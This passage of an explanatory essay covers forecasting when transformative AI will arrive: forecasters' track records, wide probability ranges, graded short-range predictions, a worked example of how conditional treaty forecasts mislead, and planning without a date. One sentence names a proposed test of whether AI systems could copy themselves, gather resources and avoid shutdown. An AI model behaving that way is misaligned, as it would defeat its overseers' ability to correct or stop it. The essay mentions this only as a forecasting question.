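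This suggests that short-run skill carries over to some extent within a subject, which is a reason to give more weight to forecasters who have been accurate about AI than to those who have been accurate about elections and wars. The comparison is loose, however, because AI changes faster than national borders and nuclear arsenals.

Alexander reports that AI forecasting systems have also underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts he mentions doubt that there is a problem. A few years of errors in one direction could be bad luck, especially since the questions all depend on the same underlying progress.

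### Proposals for practice

Ord wants forecasters to publish wide ranges instead of single years. His own 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He uses Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks to show how much uncertainty a single year leaves out. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

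A forecast with a wide range is hard to prove wrong. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI in the next five years. Suppose another forecaster gives 50%, and five years pass without it. Ord gave that outcome an 80% chance and the other forecaster gave it 50%, so it is only 1.6 times as likely under Ord's forecast. Five years of waiting would therefore provide only very weak evidence for Ord's forecast over the other.

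Forecasters therefore also need short-range questions that they can score regularly. Benaich grades the *State of AI Report*'s predictions every autumn, and of last year's ten he counted two right, five partly right and three wrong. When a prediction has several conditions, he checks all of them. Lee complains that nobody can grade "AGI 2027" this way because it states no conditions.

Some forecasters want to attach conditions about policy, such as the chance of AGI by 2035 if governments limit AI by treaty. These are more useful to governments than plain dates, but they can mislead. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments agree a treaty in 40% of fast cases and 10% of slow ones. Without a treaty, AGI arrives by 2035 in 80% of fast cases and 20% of slow ones, and a treaty halves both figures. The correct conditional forecasts are then

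with a treaty: (0.2 × 40% + 0.05 × 10%)/0.25 = 34%
without one: (0.3 × 80% + 0.45 × 20%)/0.75 = 44%.

The treaty halves the chance of AGI whether progress is fast or slow, but the forecasts make it look as if it cuts the chance by less than a quarter, because governments are more likely to agree to a treaty when progress is fast. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by giving separate figures for fast and slow progress. Ten such factors produce more than a thousand combinations, which is too many for people but not for AI forecasters. However, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to check answers about cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

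Scenarios help people picture events, but readers easily mistake them for predictions. Ord expects many people who heard of AI 2027 will dismiss its authors if 2027 passes quietly, because so many outlets reported the year as a firm date. Publishing a probability with each scenario, which the Bank of England did not do in April 2026, would let readers score the forecasts later.

Forecasters can also agree in advance on what would change their minds. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival camps negotiate bets on the questions that divide them and commit to accepting the results. Without that commitment, people react to whatever is in the news. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's views surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some users in 2025. They found this strange, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they ask how reliable people's evidence can be if one product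 changes their view of where AI is going.

Finding a good test is hard, though. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people worried about AI and sceptics to look for one. The best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would close only a small part of the gap between the two groups. A more modest step is to write down what both sides already accept, as Kapoor and Narayanan did with Kokotajlo and Lifland in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

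### Planning without a date

One reason not to rely on forecast dates is that people can interpret them to suit themselves. Ord warns that a minister who hears that AGI could take 3 years or 30 may choose whichever is convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for better forecasts won't solve this, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events are close, when there is time only for hasty measures. Some policies make sense for almost any arrival date. Narayanan, who expects slow change, recommends making society more resilient, which would also help if change came quickly.

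Other decisions depend on the odds of transformative AI arriving within a given time. Ord once thought it might be too close for another book to be worth writing, since a book takes about five years to have a real effect. With a 20% chance of transformative AI in that time, the book has an 80% chance of mattering, so it needs to do only 1.25 times as much good as something that takes effect at once. A new research field that takes 12 years to mature needs to do about twice as much good, because Ord's median is 12 years away. Someone who shares Hassabis's expectations would need either project to do far more good to justify starting it.
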